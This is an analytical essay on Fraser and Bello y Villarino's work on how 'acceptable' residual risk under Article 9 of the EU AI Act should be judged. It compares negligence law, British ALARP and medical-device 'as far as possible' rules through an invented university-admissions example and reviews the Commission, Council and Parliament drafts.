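# Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino on acceptable residual risk under the EU AI Act

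## What the draft AI Act required in 2021, and the authors' first answer

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted an amended version in 2024. The law allows some AI systems onto the market even though they can harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, provided their makers take precautions. Precautions seldom remove a danger completely, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. A law that tolerates some residual risk needs an acceptability criterion, a rule for deciding when that risk is low enough. Article 9(4) of the Commission's draft, which became Article 9(5) in the adopted Act, required residual risk to be "judged acceptable", but the draft did not define "acceptable".

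Two legal scholars, Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, tried to work out what the phrase would require in practice, first in a 2021 working paper and then in a journal article, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). Fraser, a research fellow at Queensland University of Technology, worked on how civil liability law could promote responsible automated decision-making. Bello y Villarino, a research fellow at the University of Sydney on leave from Spain's diplomatic corps, worked on the policy and regulation of machine-assisted decisions, according to Nickels's *ADM+S research fellows receive international AI + Regulation Emerging Scholar Award* (2021).

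### Which systems counted as high-risk

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) matched duties to the harm that a use of AI could do, with four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Commission wanted to ban unacceptable-risk uses, including certain manipulative systems. Limited-risk systems had light transparency duties. For example, the maker of a chatbot had to let people know they were dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk systems had only voluntary codes of conduct.

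Most of the draft concerned the high-risk AI systems in between, which it allowed on the market only if they met set requirements. A system could count as high-risk because it was a safety component in a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a machine, a toy or a medical device, or because its use was listed in Annex III of the draft. The list included systems that affect access to education, jobs and essential services, and systems for law enforcement. The Commission limited it to uses whose risks had already appeared or probably soon would, and reserved the power to add other uses within the same areas.

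The requirements applied to the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. Providers had to control the quality of their data, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and run a risk management system under Article 9. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that under Article 8(2), providers had to take the risk management system into account when meeting the other requirements, so a stricter view of acceptable risk would also mean more effort and expense on data, documentation and oversight.

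### Who checked compliance

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider had to put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the requirements. The provider carried out this check itself for nearly all the systems in Annex III. Only remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces, had to be assessed by an outside body. Safety components remained subject to the outside checks that product law already required. The European Commission explained in the *Explanatory Memorandum* accompanying the draft that internal checks combined with strong enforcement afterwards seemed a reasonable start, because the field was moving fast and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to build up. After passing its own system, the provider would sign a declaration, affix the CE mark and enter the system in a public EU database. National authorities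 could ask for the evidence later.

A provider would check its system mainly against harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request, mainly by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. A provider who follows one is presumed to comply once the EU's Official Journal has referenced it. A provider could instead rely on other specifications or general engineering knowledge, but it would then have to make its own case for compliance. Article 9(3) also tied risk management to standards by requiring risk measures to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", including as reflected in standards. In 2021 there was no harmonised standard for AI risk management.

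### Article 9(4), step by step

Fraser (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, a short summary of the joint article under the same title, asks the reader to imagine developing a system to evaluate university applications throughout Europe. The system is high-risk because it affects access to education. Fraser gives no further details, but the developer might find, for example, that the system misreads foreign school transcripts, and that it underrates applicants from small schools because its training data included few of them.

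Article 9(2) required the developer to identify these hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, and adopt measures against them. Under Article 9(4), those measures had to make both the residual risk "associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk of the system acceptable. Good average performance therefore could not excuse a serious problem with foreign transcripts. Showing that each error was small on its own would not be enough either, because an applicant from a small foreign school would be affected by both errors.

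The judgement covered both the system's intended purpose and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If the developer meant the score to help admissions staff, but could foresee that overworked staff would reject everyone below a cut-off without reading the files, the judgement had to include the risks of that practice.

The draft also put the precautions in order:

- Design came first. The provider had to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through adequate design and development, here perhaps by collecting more data on small schools and retraining the model.
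- For risks that design could not eliminate, the provider had to add mitigation and control measures "where appropriate". The system might send every foreign transcript to a human reader.
- The provider then had to inform users about what remained and, where appropriate, train them. Article 13 spelled out some of the content, including foreseeable circumstances that could lead to harm and the system's performance for the groups it was meant for.

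In the draft, "user" meant the organisation operating the system, so the provider had to tell the university about the residual risk but did not have to tell the applicant, who bears it. The provider also had to consider how much technical knowledge and training to expect of the user, and the setting in which the system would run. An admissions office with no statistician might misunderstand a warning about error rates, which is a reason to build more of the protection into the design.

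The words "as far as possible" (AFAP) appear only in the design step. The later steps use the softer terms "adequate" and "where appropriate".

### What the wording left open

Article 9(4) required that residual risk "is judged acceptable" but did not say by whom. Most providers would certify their own systems, so in practice the first to judge would be the developer, who pays for the precautions and profits from the sale. An authority might later disagree, but the article gave authorities no better criterion than it gave developers.

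The draft also set no error rate or point of comparison, so the developer could not tell whether to compare the system with a perfect one, the best rival product or the admissions staff it would assist. Existing definitions help little. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety into standards, defines tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context based on the current values of society, but this definition does not help a developer work out what society accepts.

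The relationship between "acceptable" and "as far as possible" is also unclear. On the most natural reading, they are separate conditions. A provider might reduce a risk as far as possible and still have an unacceptable system, which it would then have to keep off the market. Or a risk might already be acceptable but still reducible, and the design step suggests that the provider would have to keep reducing it. The draft gave no stopping point for that case. Fraser expected standards and the state of the art to act as a "pressure valve", since a provider who had matched the state of the art could say that it had reduced the risk as far as possible. That would give providers a stopping point, but whoever wrote the standards or set industry practice would decide where it was.

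The largest gap concerned cost and benefit. Suppose the admissions system handles 100,000 applications a year and, after the first precautions, wrongly rejects 400 qualified people. Another round of data collection would cost €2 million and reduce that number to 390. In a cost–benefit comparison, the developer would consider whether the precaution is worth its cost, given the risk it removes. It would cost €200,000 for each wrongful rejection avoided in the first year, and many people would think the money better spent elsewhere. Under a literal reading of AFAP, the developer must take the precaution anyway, because it is possible. And as Fraser observes, a developer can always add one more measure.

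In a risk–benefit comparison, the question is whether the whole system's benefits justify its risks. If admissions staff working alone would have wrongly rejected 900 qualified applicants, the system is an improvement even with 400 errors, and a precaution so expensive that universities abandoned it would leave applicants worse off. If the staff would have wrongly rejected 100, the system might be unacceptable however much its developer had spent on it. Article 9(4) mentioned neither comparison.

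### The 2021 working paper

Most early commentary on the draft discussed which systems to ban or classify as high-risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino instead asked what would satisfy Article 9(4) once a system was classified as high-risk. As far as they knew, nobody had yet examined the provision in detail. Their paper, "Where Residual Risks Reside", appeared on the repository SSRN as a working draft. An earlier version, subtitled "Lessons for Europe's Risk-Based AI Regulation From Other Domains", won an emerging scholars' award from the University of Ottawa's AI + Society Initiative. The Initiative published the abstract, which outlines the argument.

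Fraser and Bello y Villarino first argue that Article 9(4), read in context, calls for precautions proportionate to the risks they address. This reading has support in the European Commission's own promise of a "balanced and proportionate" approach, limited to the minimum necessary requirements, that would not disproportionately raise the cost of bringing AI to market. A duty to spend without limit on ever smaller risks would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

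In *Between risk management and proportionality*, written in September 2021, Mahler (2022) examines what the Commission meant by a risk-based approach in a draft that contains the word "risk" 344 times. Mahler concludes, however, that the tiers serve mainly to keep the legislation proportionate, and only secondarily to manage risk. In Mahler's view, the draft defined AI so broadly that uniform rules would have burdened a great deal of harmless and useful software, so the tiers confine the heavy duties to a smaller group of systems.

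Mahler did not discuss Article 9(4) directly, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino later described their own work as building on his concern with proportion. But his analysis also allows an objection to their reading. If the tiers already make the law proportionate by sparing most systems, then the rules for high-risk systems can be as strict as they look, and "as far as possible" can be read literally. One passage of the memorandum fits this objection well, since it calls the proposal proportionate because it imposes burdens only where an AI system is likely to pose high risks. The same passage also describes the costs to businesses as proportionate to the objectives achieved, which is closer to the authors' reading. Their interpretation of the 2021 text is reasonable, but a strict regulator would have had a respectable argument against it, and two years later they were arguing for different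 wording.

The abstract also claims, more plausibly, that even if Article 9(4) does call for proportion, it leaves the people who must apply it "in the dark" about how to achieve it. A close reading of Article 9 could supply some of the missing guidance, and Jonas Schuett published one in 2023 in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, where the second Fraser and Bello y Villarino paper also appeared. As Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe it, Schuett's paper explains what each paragraph of Article 9 does and how the paragraphs fit together, offers working definitions for terms the draft left undefined, and suggests extending the duties to the way a provider's organisation manages risk. This helps a provider set up the process, but the developer of the admissions system would still have to decide whether 400 wrongful rejections are too many.

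The working paper recommended a cost–benefit approach to that decision, using principles from European medical device regulation and from the negligence and workplace safety law of common law countries, where the same problem had arisen earlier. The authors call these "mid-level principles". They are more definite than an instruction to be proportionate but less definite than a numerical limit. According to the abstract, the paper applies them to hypothetical and real systems with different risks and benefits.

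Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge in their abstract that borrowing a method of comparison does not settle how much weight each side should get. In the admissions case, the developer pays for a precaution and strangers benefit from it. Someone has to decide how many euros a developer should spend to spare one applicant a wrongful rejection, and whether the figure should rise if the errors fall mostly on one ethnic group. A developer can do the arithmetic once it has these weights, but it has no special authority to choose them and has a financial interest in choosing low ones. Fraser and Bello y Villarino did not claim to have answers to the difficult weighting questions, and called on European policymakers for more clarity.

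## How workplace safety, negligence and medical device law limit the duty to reduce risk

Article 9(4) left open the old question of when a business has taken enough precautions. Courts deciding negligence claims, British safety inspectors and European medical device certifiers have all had to answer it, and their answers differ. Medical device law is the closest to the draft AI Act, because Article 9(4) follows its wording. Weighing a precaution against a risk is an older practice that comes from the courts.

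### Negligence and the reasonable person

A business is negligent if it fails to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken and someone is harmed as a result. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino's summary of the cases, courts in common law countries such as England, Australia and the United States decide what was reasonable by considering four factors: the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions, and how the precautions would affect the activity's usefulness.

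Judge Learned Hand expressed the first three as a formula in an American appeal case, United States v Carroll Towing Co. (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and it sank with its cargo. Hand reasoned that the owner is negligent if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than P × L, where P is the probability of such an accident and L is the loss it would cause. If an unattended barge has a 1% chance of causing $50,000 of damage, the expected loss is $500, so an owner who could have kept someone aboard for $300 should have done so. Where a precaution reduces the risk without eliminating it, the owner compares its cost with the reduction in expected loss, which is the cost–benefit comparison.

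In Bolton v Stone (1951), a cricket ball hit out of the ground injured a woman on the road outside. Players had hit a ball into that road only about six times in some thirty years, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found that the club had not been negligent. Lord Reid weighed how likely a ball was to hit someone and how serious the injury would be. But he refused to consider the difficulty of precautions, and thought a club that could not play without creating a substantial risk should not play on that ground.

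Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite both cases for the four factors, which makes the doctrine look more uniform than it is. Under Hand's formula, an owner may run a large risk if removing it would cost even more, but Lord Reid would not have allowed that.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that courts seldom apply the formula numerically, because they rarely have reliable probabilities or values to put into it. Courts try instead to avoid precautions that are obviously too great or too small for the risk. Some legal systems also disregard trivial risks. In New South Wales, for example, the Civil Liability Act 2002 requires no precautions against insignificant risks. The fourth factor, usefulness, explains why speed limits are not set at five kilometres an hour. Such a limit would prevent nearly all serious collisions, but it would also remove most of the benefit of having cars.

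Continental European lawyers use the four-factor list less, although it appears in French and German legal writing. The nearest common statement is Article 4:102(1) of the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of non-binding model rules drafted by academics. The article describes the conduct of a reasonable person in the circumstances and mentions the dangerousness of the activity, the foreseeability of the damage, and the availability and cost of precautions or alternative methods. These all have counterparts in the common law test.

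It also lists considerations that the four factors leave implicit: the nature and value of the interest at stake, the expertise expected of the person carrying on the activity, and any relationship of "special reliance" between the parties. These would count against the developer of an admissions system, since applicants have a great deal at stake and no way to check the system's output. The list does not include the usefulness of the activity, though the words "in particular" leave room for it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that the European and common law approaches differ mainly in emphasis. That seems fair, though the weight given to a system's usefulness may vary between countries.

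### Workplace safety and "gross disproportion"

British workplace safety law gives more weight to a risk than to the burden of averting it. The leading case, Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), arose after a miner died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board could escape liability by showing that further precautions had not been "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained that this phrase is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and has a defence only if the two are in "gross disproportion", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

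Unlike Hand's formula, the Edwards test requires a business to take precautions that cost somewhat more than they save, and the business must prove that a precaution's cost is disproportionate. This standard is usually called "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly would not be.

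For the cases in between, analysts sometimes use a "disproportion factor". According to UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view that circulated among British pipeline operators, a business may reject a measure if its cost is more than its benefit multiplied by this factor. With a factor of 3, a business must take a measure that prevents £100,000 of expected harm unless the measure costs more than £300,000.

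Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who would later recommend ALARP for the AI Act, write that the permitted disproportion rises with the risk. Citing HSE's guidelines for inspectors, they add that "at least in some quarters" it rises exponentially.

The first half of the claim is right. The judges in Edwards had already said that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows, and pipeline operators still quote the passage in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020). In its principles for cost–benefit analysis, HSE likewise tells inspectors that the higher the risk, the higher the ratio of costs to benefits can be before the costs count as grossly disproportionate. Its rules of thumb, which go back to the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, are a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high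 ones.

The word "exponential" has much weaker support. HSE states that it has no algorithm for deciding when disproportion is gross, and two values for public risk cannot establish the shape of a curve. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a withdrawn internal HSE circular on hazardous installations, set a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks that are nearly acceptable to everyone, and at least 10 for risks on the edge of being intolerable. Between those points it left the factor to professional judgement. The circular also notes that the 2001 guidelines for inspectors require gross disproportion without defining "gross". HSE has since archived those guidelines while it reviews them.

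In most ALARP decisions, inspectors ask whether the business follows "good practice" rather than applying a disproportion factor. Good practice means precautions that HSE, after discussion with employers, unions and others, has recognised as enough to satisfy the law. A stricter precaution does not become compulsory because a few firms have adopted it. Where a technology is too new for good practice to exist, the business has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it, working from first principles. HSE accepts a cost-benefit analysis only as one part of that argument.

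The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which applies the same standard to nuclear sites, adds two rules in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025). A firm cannot justify skipping a precaution by saying that it can't afford it. The firm may count only the sacrifice it bears itself, including lost profit.

ONR also treats whether a risk is ALARP and whether society should tolerate it as separate questions. A firm may have done everything reasonably practicable and still run an unacceptable risk. Article 9(4) separated the same two questions, but British regulators have published numerical levels for nuclear safety to help decide whether a risk should be tolerated.

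The gross disproportion test is now contested in Britain. In the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), one judge called it "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which mentions only what is reasonably practicable. Nail (2025), *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes the remark in an article from a law firm that lobbied for a change. In November 2025 an official review of nuclear regulation recommended a broader test of proportionality. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) explains that the new test would also cover whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity, and that it could affect other hazardous industries.

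ALARP has been in use for more than seventy-five years and is familiar to risk managers, but its central term, "grossly disproportionate", still has no settled legal definition. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government said it would define the term in legislation for the nuclear industry and hoped to finish by the end of 2026.

### Medical devices and the meaning of "as far as possible"

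European medical device directives required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" (AFAP) well before the AI Act. Manufacturers usually showed compliance by following ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that the 2009 edition treated AFAP as much the same as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). A manufacturer could consider cost, provided it gave far more weight to safety. Manufacturers also normally scored each risk for probability and severity and left the lowest-scoring risks alone.

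The European Commission objected in 2010. An annex to the 2012 European edition, EN ISO 14971:2012, then made clear that manufacturers had to reduce every risk as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations", which is the narrow reading of AFAP.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that the narrow reading failed in practice. In 2014 the group representing notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices, reported that it had become unclear "where to stop reducing risk" before a product could go on sale. Industry commentators doubted that any business would ignore cost completely. A trade magazine advised manufacturers who wanted to track the economic impact of risk to "create a separate document for that purpose". Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this amounted to telling manufacturers to conceal their cost–benefit analyses.

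The certifiers' complaint is the best of this evidence because they had to apply the rule and they described a real gap in it. The advice about a separate document is more ambiguous. A company has good reasons to keep its business risks out of a file about risks to patients, and a manufacturer that did so might have been obeying the new rule. The authors also don't show how many manufacturers took the advice, or whether any rejected a precaution because of an analysis the certifier never saw.

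This evidence shows how the industry reacted, but not whether devices became safer or more expensive after 2012, or whether useful ones disappeared from the market. Companies that pay for precautions can be expected to dislike a rule that ignores their cost, even if it saves lives. The episode supports the claim that narrow AFAP gives no stopping point, but it does not show that patients were worse off under it.

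Medical device certifiers eventually settled on industry practice as the limit of the duty to reduce risk. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who credit a consultant for the explanation, certifiers now accept "state of the art" precautions as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risks as far as possible. In this field, "state of the art" means something close to current good practice. British workplace safety inspectors also rely on good practice, but only once the regulator has recognised it.

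The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 kept AFAP and defined it as reducing risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". The international guidance on ISO 14971 gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. Lowering its power would reduce the risk of injury, but below a certain level the unit would stop working properly, so the manufacturer does not have to reduce the power that far. The manufacturer must also judge whether the benefits of the finished device outweigh its remaining risks, so a dangerous device with little medical value fails however carefully the manufacturer designed it.

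The 2017 definition includes a risk–benefit comparison but does not mention money. A manufacturer can sometimes leave out a precaution because it makes a device clumsy, but apparently never just because it makes the device expensive. The ISO guidance is more lenient, allowing manufacturers to consider whether a precaution would make the device so expensive that nobody could obtain it, but it warns against using economics to justify unnecessary risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite this document as "ISO TR 24972:2020", almost certainly a slip for ISO/TR 24971:2020, the guidance on applying ISO 14971.

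The Commission's draft of the AI Act copied the phrase "as far as possible" from medical device law but omitted its definition. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found no explanation for the omission and inferred that the Commission wanted the narrow reading. The Commission's conduct in 2010 makes that plausible, but an omission is weak evidence of intention. The draft also separately required the remaining risk to be "acceptable", which could have allowed for the same considerations.

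### One admissions system under four rules

An invented example shows how far apart these rules are. A university admissions system brings benefits worth €2,000,000 a year, mostly in staff time. It also wrongly rejects some qualified applicants, and its provider values this harm at €500,000 a year. The provider could take any of four measures:

- Measure A, correcting the way the system reads foreign transcripts, costs €50,000 a year and removes €300,000 of harm.
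- Measure B, having a person check borderline cases, costs €120,000 and removes €100,000.
- Measure C, collecting data on very small schools, costs €400,000 and removes €20,000.
- Measure D, switching off the ranking of applicants, costs no money and removes €10,000, but it lowers the yearly benefit by €400,000.

The table shows which measures the provider would have to take under each rule. The ALARP column assumes a disproportion factor of 3.

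| Measure | Cost–benefit comparison | ALARP | AFAP as defined for medical devices | Narrow AFAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | No | No | Yes |
| Harm left each year | €200,000 | €100,000 | €80,000 | €70,000 |

Measure B costs 1.2 times the harm it removes, so it fails a plain comparison of cost and harm but falls well within the factor of 3. Measure C costs 20 times the harm it removes. Any factor from 1.2 to just under 20 would therefore give the same result. Moving from ALARP to the medical device rule means spending another €400,000 a year to prevent €20,000 of harm.

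Measure D fails the medical device test because it sacrifices a fifth of the benefit to remove an eighth of the harm remaining after A, B and C. The ratio of benefit to harm would fall from 25 to about 23. If only €20,000 of harm remained, D would remove half of it and the ratio would improve, so the provider would have to give up €400,000 of benefit to prevent €10,000 of harm. Taken as literal arithmetic, the device rule can therefore become more demanding as the remaining risk shrinks. By contrast, under ALARP the permitted disproportion between sacrifice and risk reduction shrinks along with the risk.

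D is also hard to assess under ALARP. If the provider can count only its own sacrifice, as ONR tells nuclear operators, it can reject D only when the less useful system costs it more than €30,000 in lost profit. If the universities bore the whole loss, the provider would have to adopt D. The case is easier under negligence law, where the usefulness of the activity is one of the four factors.

All the harm figures depend on the price the provider puts on a wrongful rejection. Suppose the provider arrived at €500,000 by counting 500 rejections at €1,000 each. Measure C would then spare 20 applicants a year. At a price of €7,000, ALARP with the same factor would require C as well. At €390, it would no longer require even B. Tripling the price has the same effect on ALARP as a disproportion factor of 3, so a provider that is free to set the price can cancel out the protection the factor is meant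 to give by setting it low.

British safety regulators limit this problem for deaths by using a common figure for each death prevented, which was about £1 million in HSE's withdrawn circular. No comparable figure exists for a lost university place, and it is hard to see how anyone would calculate one, because a wrongful rejection can delay one applicant by a year and end another's hope of becoming a doctor.

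Adding the rejections together also hides who is rejected. If the 20 applicants whom C would help all come from schools that serve one minority, refusing C leaves a pattern of discrimination in place, but the calculated harm is still only €20,000. The universities receive most of the €2,000,000 in benefits, and the rejected applicants receive none.

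## What the authors proposed in 2023

By the summer of 2023, the EU institutions had three versions of the residual-risk rule. The Council settled its position in December 2022. Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary in its legislative database. Negotiators from both bodies and the Commission then had to agree on one text. Fraser and Bello y Villarino published their journal article that August, hoping to influence the negotiations or, failing that, how people later interpreted the Act.

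In the 2021 working paper, Fraser and Bello y Villarino had read the Commission's draft as already calling for proportionate precautions. In 2023 they called the draft's approach "unworkable" and asked legislators to replace it. Their July preprint still used the Commission's phrase, saying that a precaution's effect on a system's usefulness should help decide whether a provider had reduced a risk "as far as possible". In the published version, that effect helps decide whether the provider has reduced the risk "to an acceptable level". Parliament had proposed different wording, so they no longer needed to read the Commission's phrase so loosely.

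### Three drafts of one rule

| Draft | Risks the provider must manage | How far the provider must go |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Known and foreseeable risks | Reduce risks "as far as possible" (AFAP) through design, until residual risk "is judged acceptable" |
| Council, December 2022 | Only risks "most likely to occur", and only those that design or technical information can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate | The authors report no change |
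| Parliament, June 2023 | Known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks | Reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", involving experts and stakeholders "when relevant"; weigh measures against the system's benefits; residual risk must be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" |

Fraser and Bello y Villarino think the Council's limit to likely risks may be too narrow. Suppose there is a small chance each year that the admissions system misreads a new exam format and rejects every applicant from one country. The provider could leave out that risk because it is unlikely, even though it is grave. The Council's second limit would exclude any risk that nobody can reasonably mitigate, although such a risk may be the best reason to keep a system off the market.

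The authors prefer Parliament's text but slightly misreport it, placing both of its main phrases in Amendment 269. In Parliament's own document, "reasonably judged to be acceptable" is in Amendment 268, and Amendment 269 contains "as far as technically feasible" and the reference to stakeholders. The weighing against benefits is in Amendment 273.

The amendments also give the authors less support than they suggest:

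- Amendment 273 belongs to the paragraph on testing. It tells providers to weigh risk *measures* against the system's benefits, which helps a provider reject a precaution that would make the system less useful. It does not tell them to weigh the remaining *risks* against those benefits.
- None of Parliament's changes to Article 9 mentions cost. The nearest is Amendment 267, which asks for "appropriate and proportionate implementation". The authors bring cost in through the word "reasonably". That is a natural reading for a negligence lawyer, but a strict regulator could have rejected it.
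- Amendment 269 involves stakeholders in designing precautions, and only "when relevant". The authors describe this as a role in judging whether the risk is acceptable, which would be a larger one.

"As far as technically feasible" is also strict when read alone, since a precaution can be technically feasible but ruinously expensive. Fraser and Bello y Villarino admit that the phrase needs "reading down" in light of Parliament's other changes. They think its advantage over AFAP is that the Commission has no history of interpreting it literally.

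### How "state of the art" becomes the stopping point

The case against AFAP starts from medical device certifiers' complaint that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expect the same problem with AI, whose risks are hard to predict. Since AI providers have to stop somewhere, they think providers will stop where device makers do, at the "state of the art".

In a December 2022 draft of its request to the standards bodies, the Commission defined the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", which need not include experimental research. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call the term vague "to the point of being circular". Standards are supposed to reflect the state of the art, but providers will look in the standards to find out what it is. The definition also leaves open whether providers must take the strongest precautions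 that current technology allows or, as with medical devices, only those that competent firms usually take.

The authors worry mainly about who would decide how much risk is acceptable. The people who write technical standards come mostly from the technology industry and have little experience with human rights. They usually specify technical features and processes, which is different from deciding how many wrongful rejections a society should tolerate. The authors quote the Commission, which wrote in 2000 that judging acceptable risk is "an eminently political responsibility".

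Large technology companies would have influence too, because other developers tend to copy firms that have spent heavily on research into ethical AI. The authors give Google as an example. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept and speed up its product reviews to avoid falling behind OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The authors concede that Google might have been too cautious before, but they object that it changed its acceptable level of risk for purely commercial reasons.

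Google's decision is good evidence of how a firm's appetite for risk can change, but weaker evidence about the state of the art. One company's decision lowers the general standard only if other firms follow and standards writers accept the result. If "state of the art" means the strongest precautions available, Google's decision does not lower it. British safety inspectors prevent this kind of decline by relying only on practices that the regulator has recognised. The closest equivalent in the draft AI Act was the Commission's decision to reference a standard in the Official Journal, but this would not control industry practice outside the standards.

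Parliament's text did not solve the problem either. Amendments 258 and 267 moved the "state of the art" from Article 9 to Article 8, where it would have applied to all the requirements for high-risk systems. A provider defending its judgement as "reasonable" could still have pointed to an industry standard. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that neither rival draft differed much from the Commission's on standards, so part of their argument against AFAP also applies to the text they preferred. Parliament did, however, add official guidelines to what providers had to take into account, and the authors' proposals depend heavily on such guidance.

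### Three comparisons that reasonableness would allow

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that a reasonableness test would force providers to make their trade-offs openly. The test would allow three comparisons, which they draw from negligence and medical device law.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino proposed that a provider could weigh a precaution's cost against its benefits. They argued that providers will probably pass the cost on to the public and that a system that becomes too expensive helps nobody; their reasoning had little to do with protecting profits. They added that the most valuable systems may also be the riskiest, because they operate where the stakes are high, as in medical triage or lending.

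**Risk–benefit.** A provider could also ask whether a precaution would make the system less useful, and whether the finished system does enough good to justify its remaining risks. The second question can rule a system out. Suppose the admissions system wrongly rejects 400 qualified applicants a year, while staff working alone would wrongly reject 100. The universities save staff time, but 300 more qualified applicants are rejected each year. A reasonable judge could well find that unacceptable, however many precautions the developer had taken. The Commission's draft could have led to the same conclusion, but it gave no method for reaching it.

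The comparison becomes harder to defend when one group gets the benefits and another bears the risks. If the system saved universities €10 million, the saving would not obviously justify treating an applicant unfairly. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recognise that judgements about human rights are political as well as technical, and they give most weight to systems that would protect rights or safety. But they answer this objection only in part, because they do not say when a gain to one person can excuse violating another's rights.

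Some rights may not be open to balancing against benefits. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, cite guidelines from the Commission's expert group on AI that treat human dignity as absolute, which would mean that no benefit could justify harming it.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, offer a partial solution. They note that, in its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission declined to put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. A provider could instead rank harms by severity, as courts in effect do when they decide that one right outweighs another. Ranking avoids pricing a wrongful rejection in euros, but it doesn't settle whether an applicant should bear that harm for a university's convenience.

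**Significance.** A provider could leave the smallest risks unaddressed, because each further precaution tends to achieve less. Parliament's draft moved in this direction by limiting some duties to "significant" risks. Whether a risk seems significant depends largely on how the provider describes it. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a harm can be improbable in any single use of a system but almost certain over a year. If the admissions system handles 100,000 applications a year and wrongly rejects 400 people, each application has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly rejected. A provider could call that insignificant, while an authority counting 400 wrongful rejections a year would not. Fraser and Bello y Villarino do not say which count to use.

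### The proposals and the objections to them

Fraser and Bello y Villarino ask for five things:

- The negotiators should adopt language like Parliament's, so that reasonableness qualifies both the duty to manage risk and the acceptability criterion.
- If the institutions cannot agree between AFAP and "as far as technically feasible", they should consider ALARP, the British workplace safety standard, as a "third way" that risk managers already understand.
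- Providers should not give cost and risk equal weight, and should resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution. If an estimate of wrongful rejections runs from 100 to 900, for instance, a provider following this advice would plan for a figure near 900.
- Affected groups should have a real say, both in what counts as acceptable and in what the standards say about it.
- A public body with political legitimacy should guide the judgements. Parliament's proposed AI Office could help to write guidance, or the Commission could issue "common specifications", which are technical rules that it adopts itself when standards fall short.

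The third proposal has a good answer to the objection that weighing costs conflicts with Parliament's 2020 call for "utmost precaution" in automated decisions about justice and law enforcement. The comparison of costs and benefits need not be even, and ALARP shows how a law can weight it in favour of safety. The authors also think ALARP suits AI because AI has many improbable but very grave risks, and as the risk grows, ALARP can require a greater disproportion between costs and benefits to justify omitting a precaution.

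Fraser and Bello y Villarino find it harder to explain why engineers should make these judgements, which they call "a strong objection". Judges have constitutional authority to weigh rights and interests, and critics still accuse them of passing off their own preferences as those of a "reasonable person". Engineers have no such authority and must decide before anyone has used the system. The authors reply that engineers still make the decision under AFAP, but it is hidden behind the "state of the art". This is a convincing reason to prefer reasonableness to AFAP, but a weak reason to leave the judgement with providers. Official guidance would only partly help, because each provider would still be applying general principles to its own product.

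Providers also have an incentive to resolve doubts in favour of lower costs. ALARP gives some protection, but a provider can undo it by putting a low price on the harm. Gasiola and colleagues, writing about the adopted Act, warn of "risk hacking", where providers choose whichever measurement method suits them. For example, a provider might deliberately collect little data, observe no harm, and put the probability of harm at zero. The authors' rule on uncertainty addresses this, because missing data would count against the provider, but it does not stop a provider from putting a low price on the harm.

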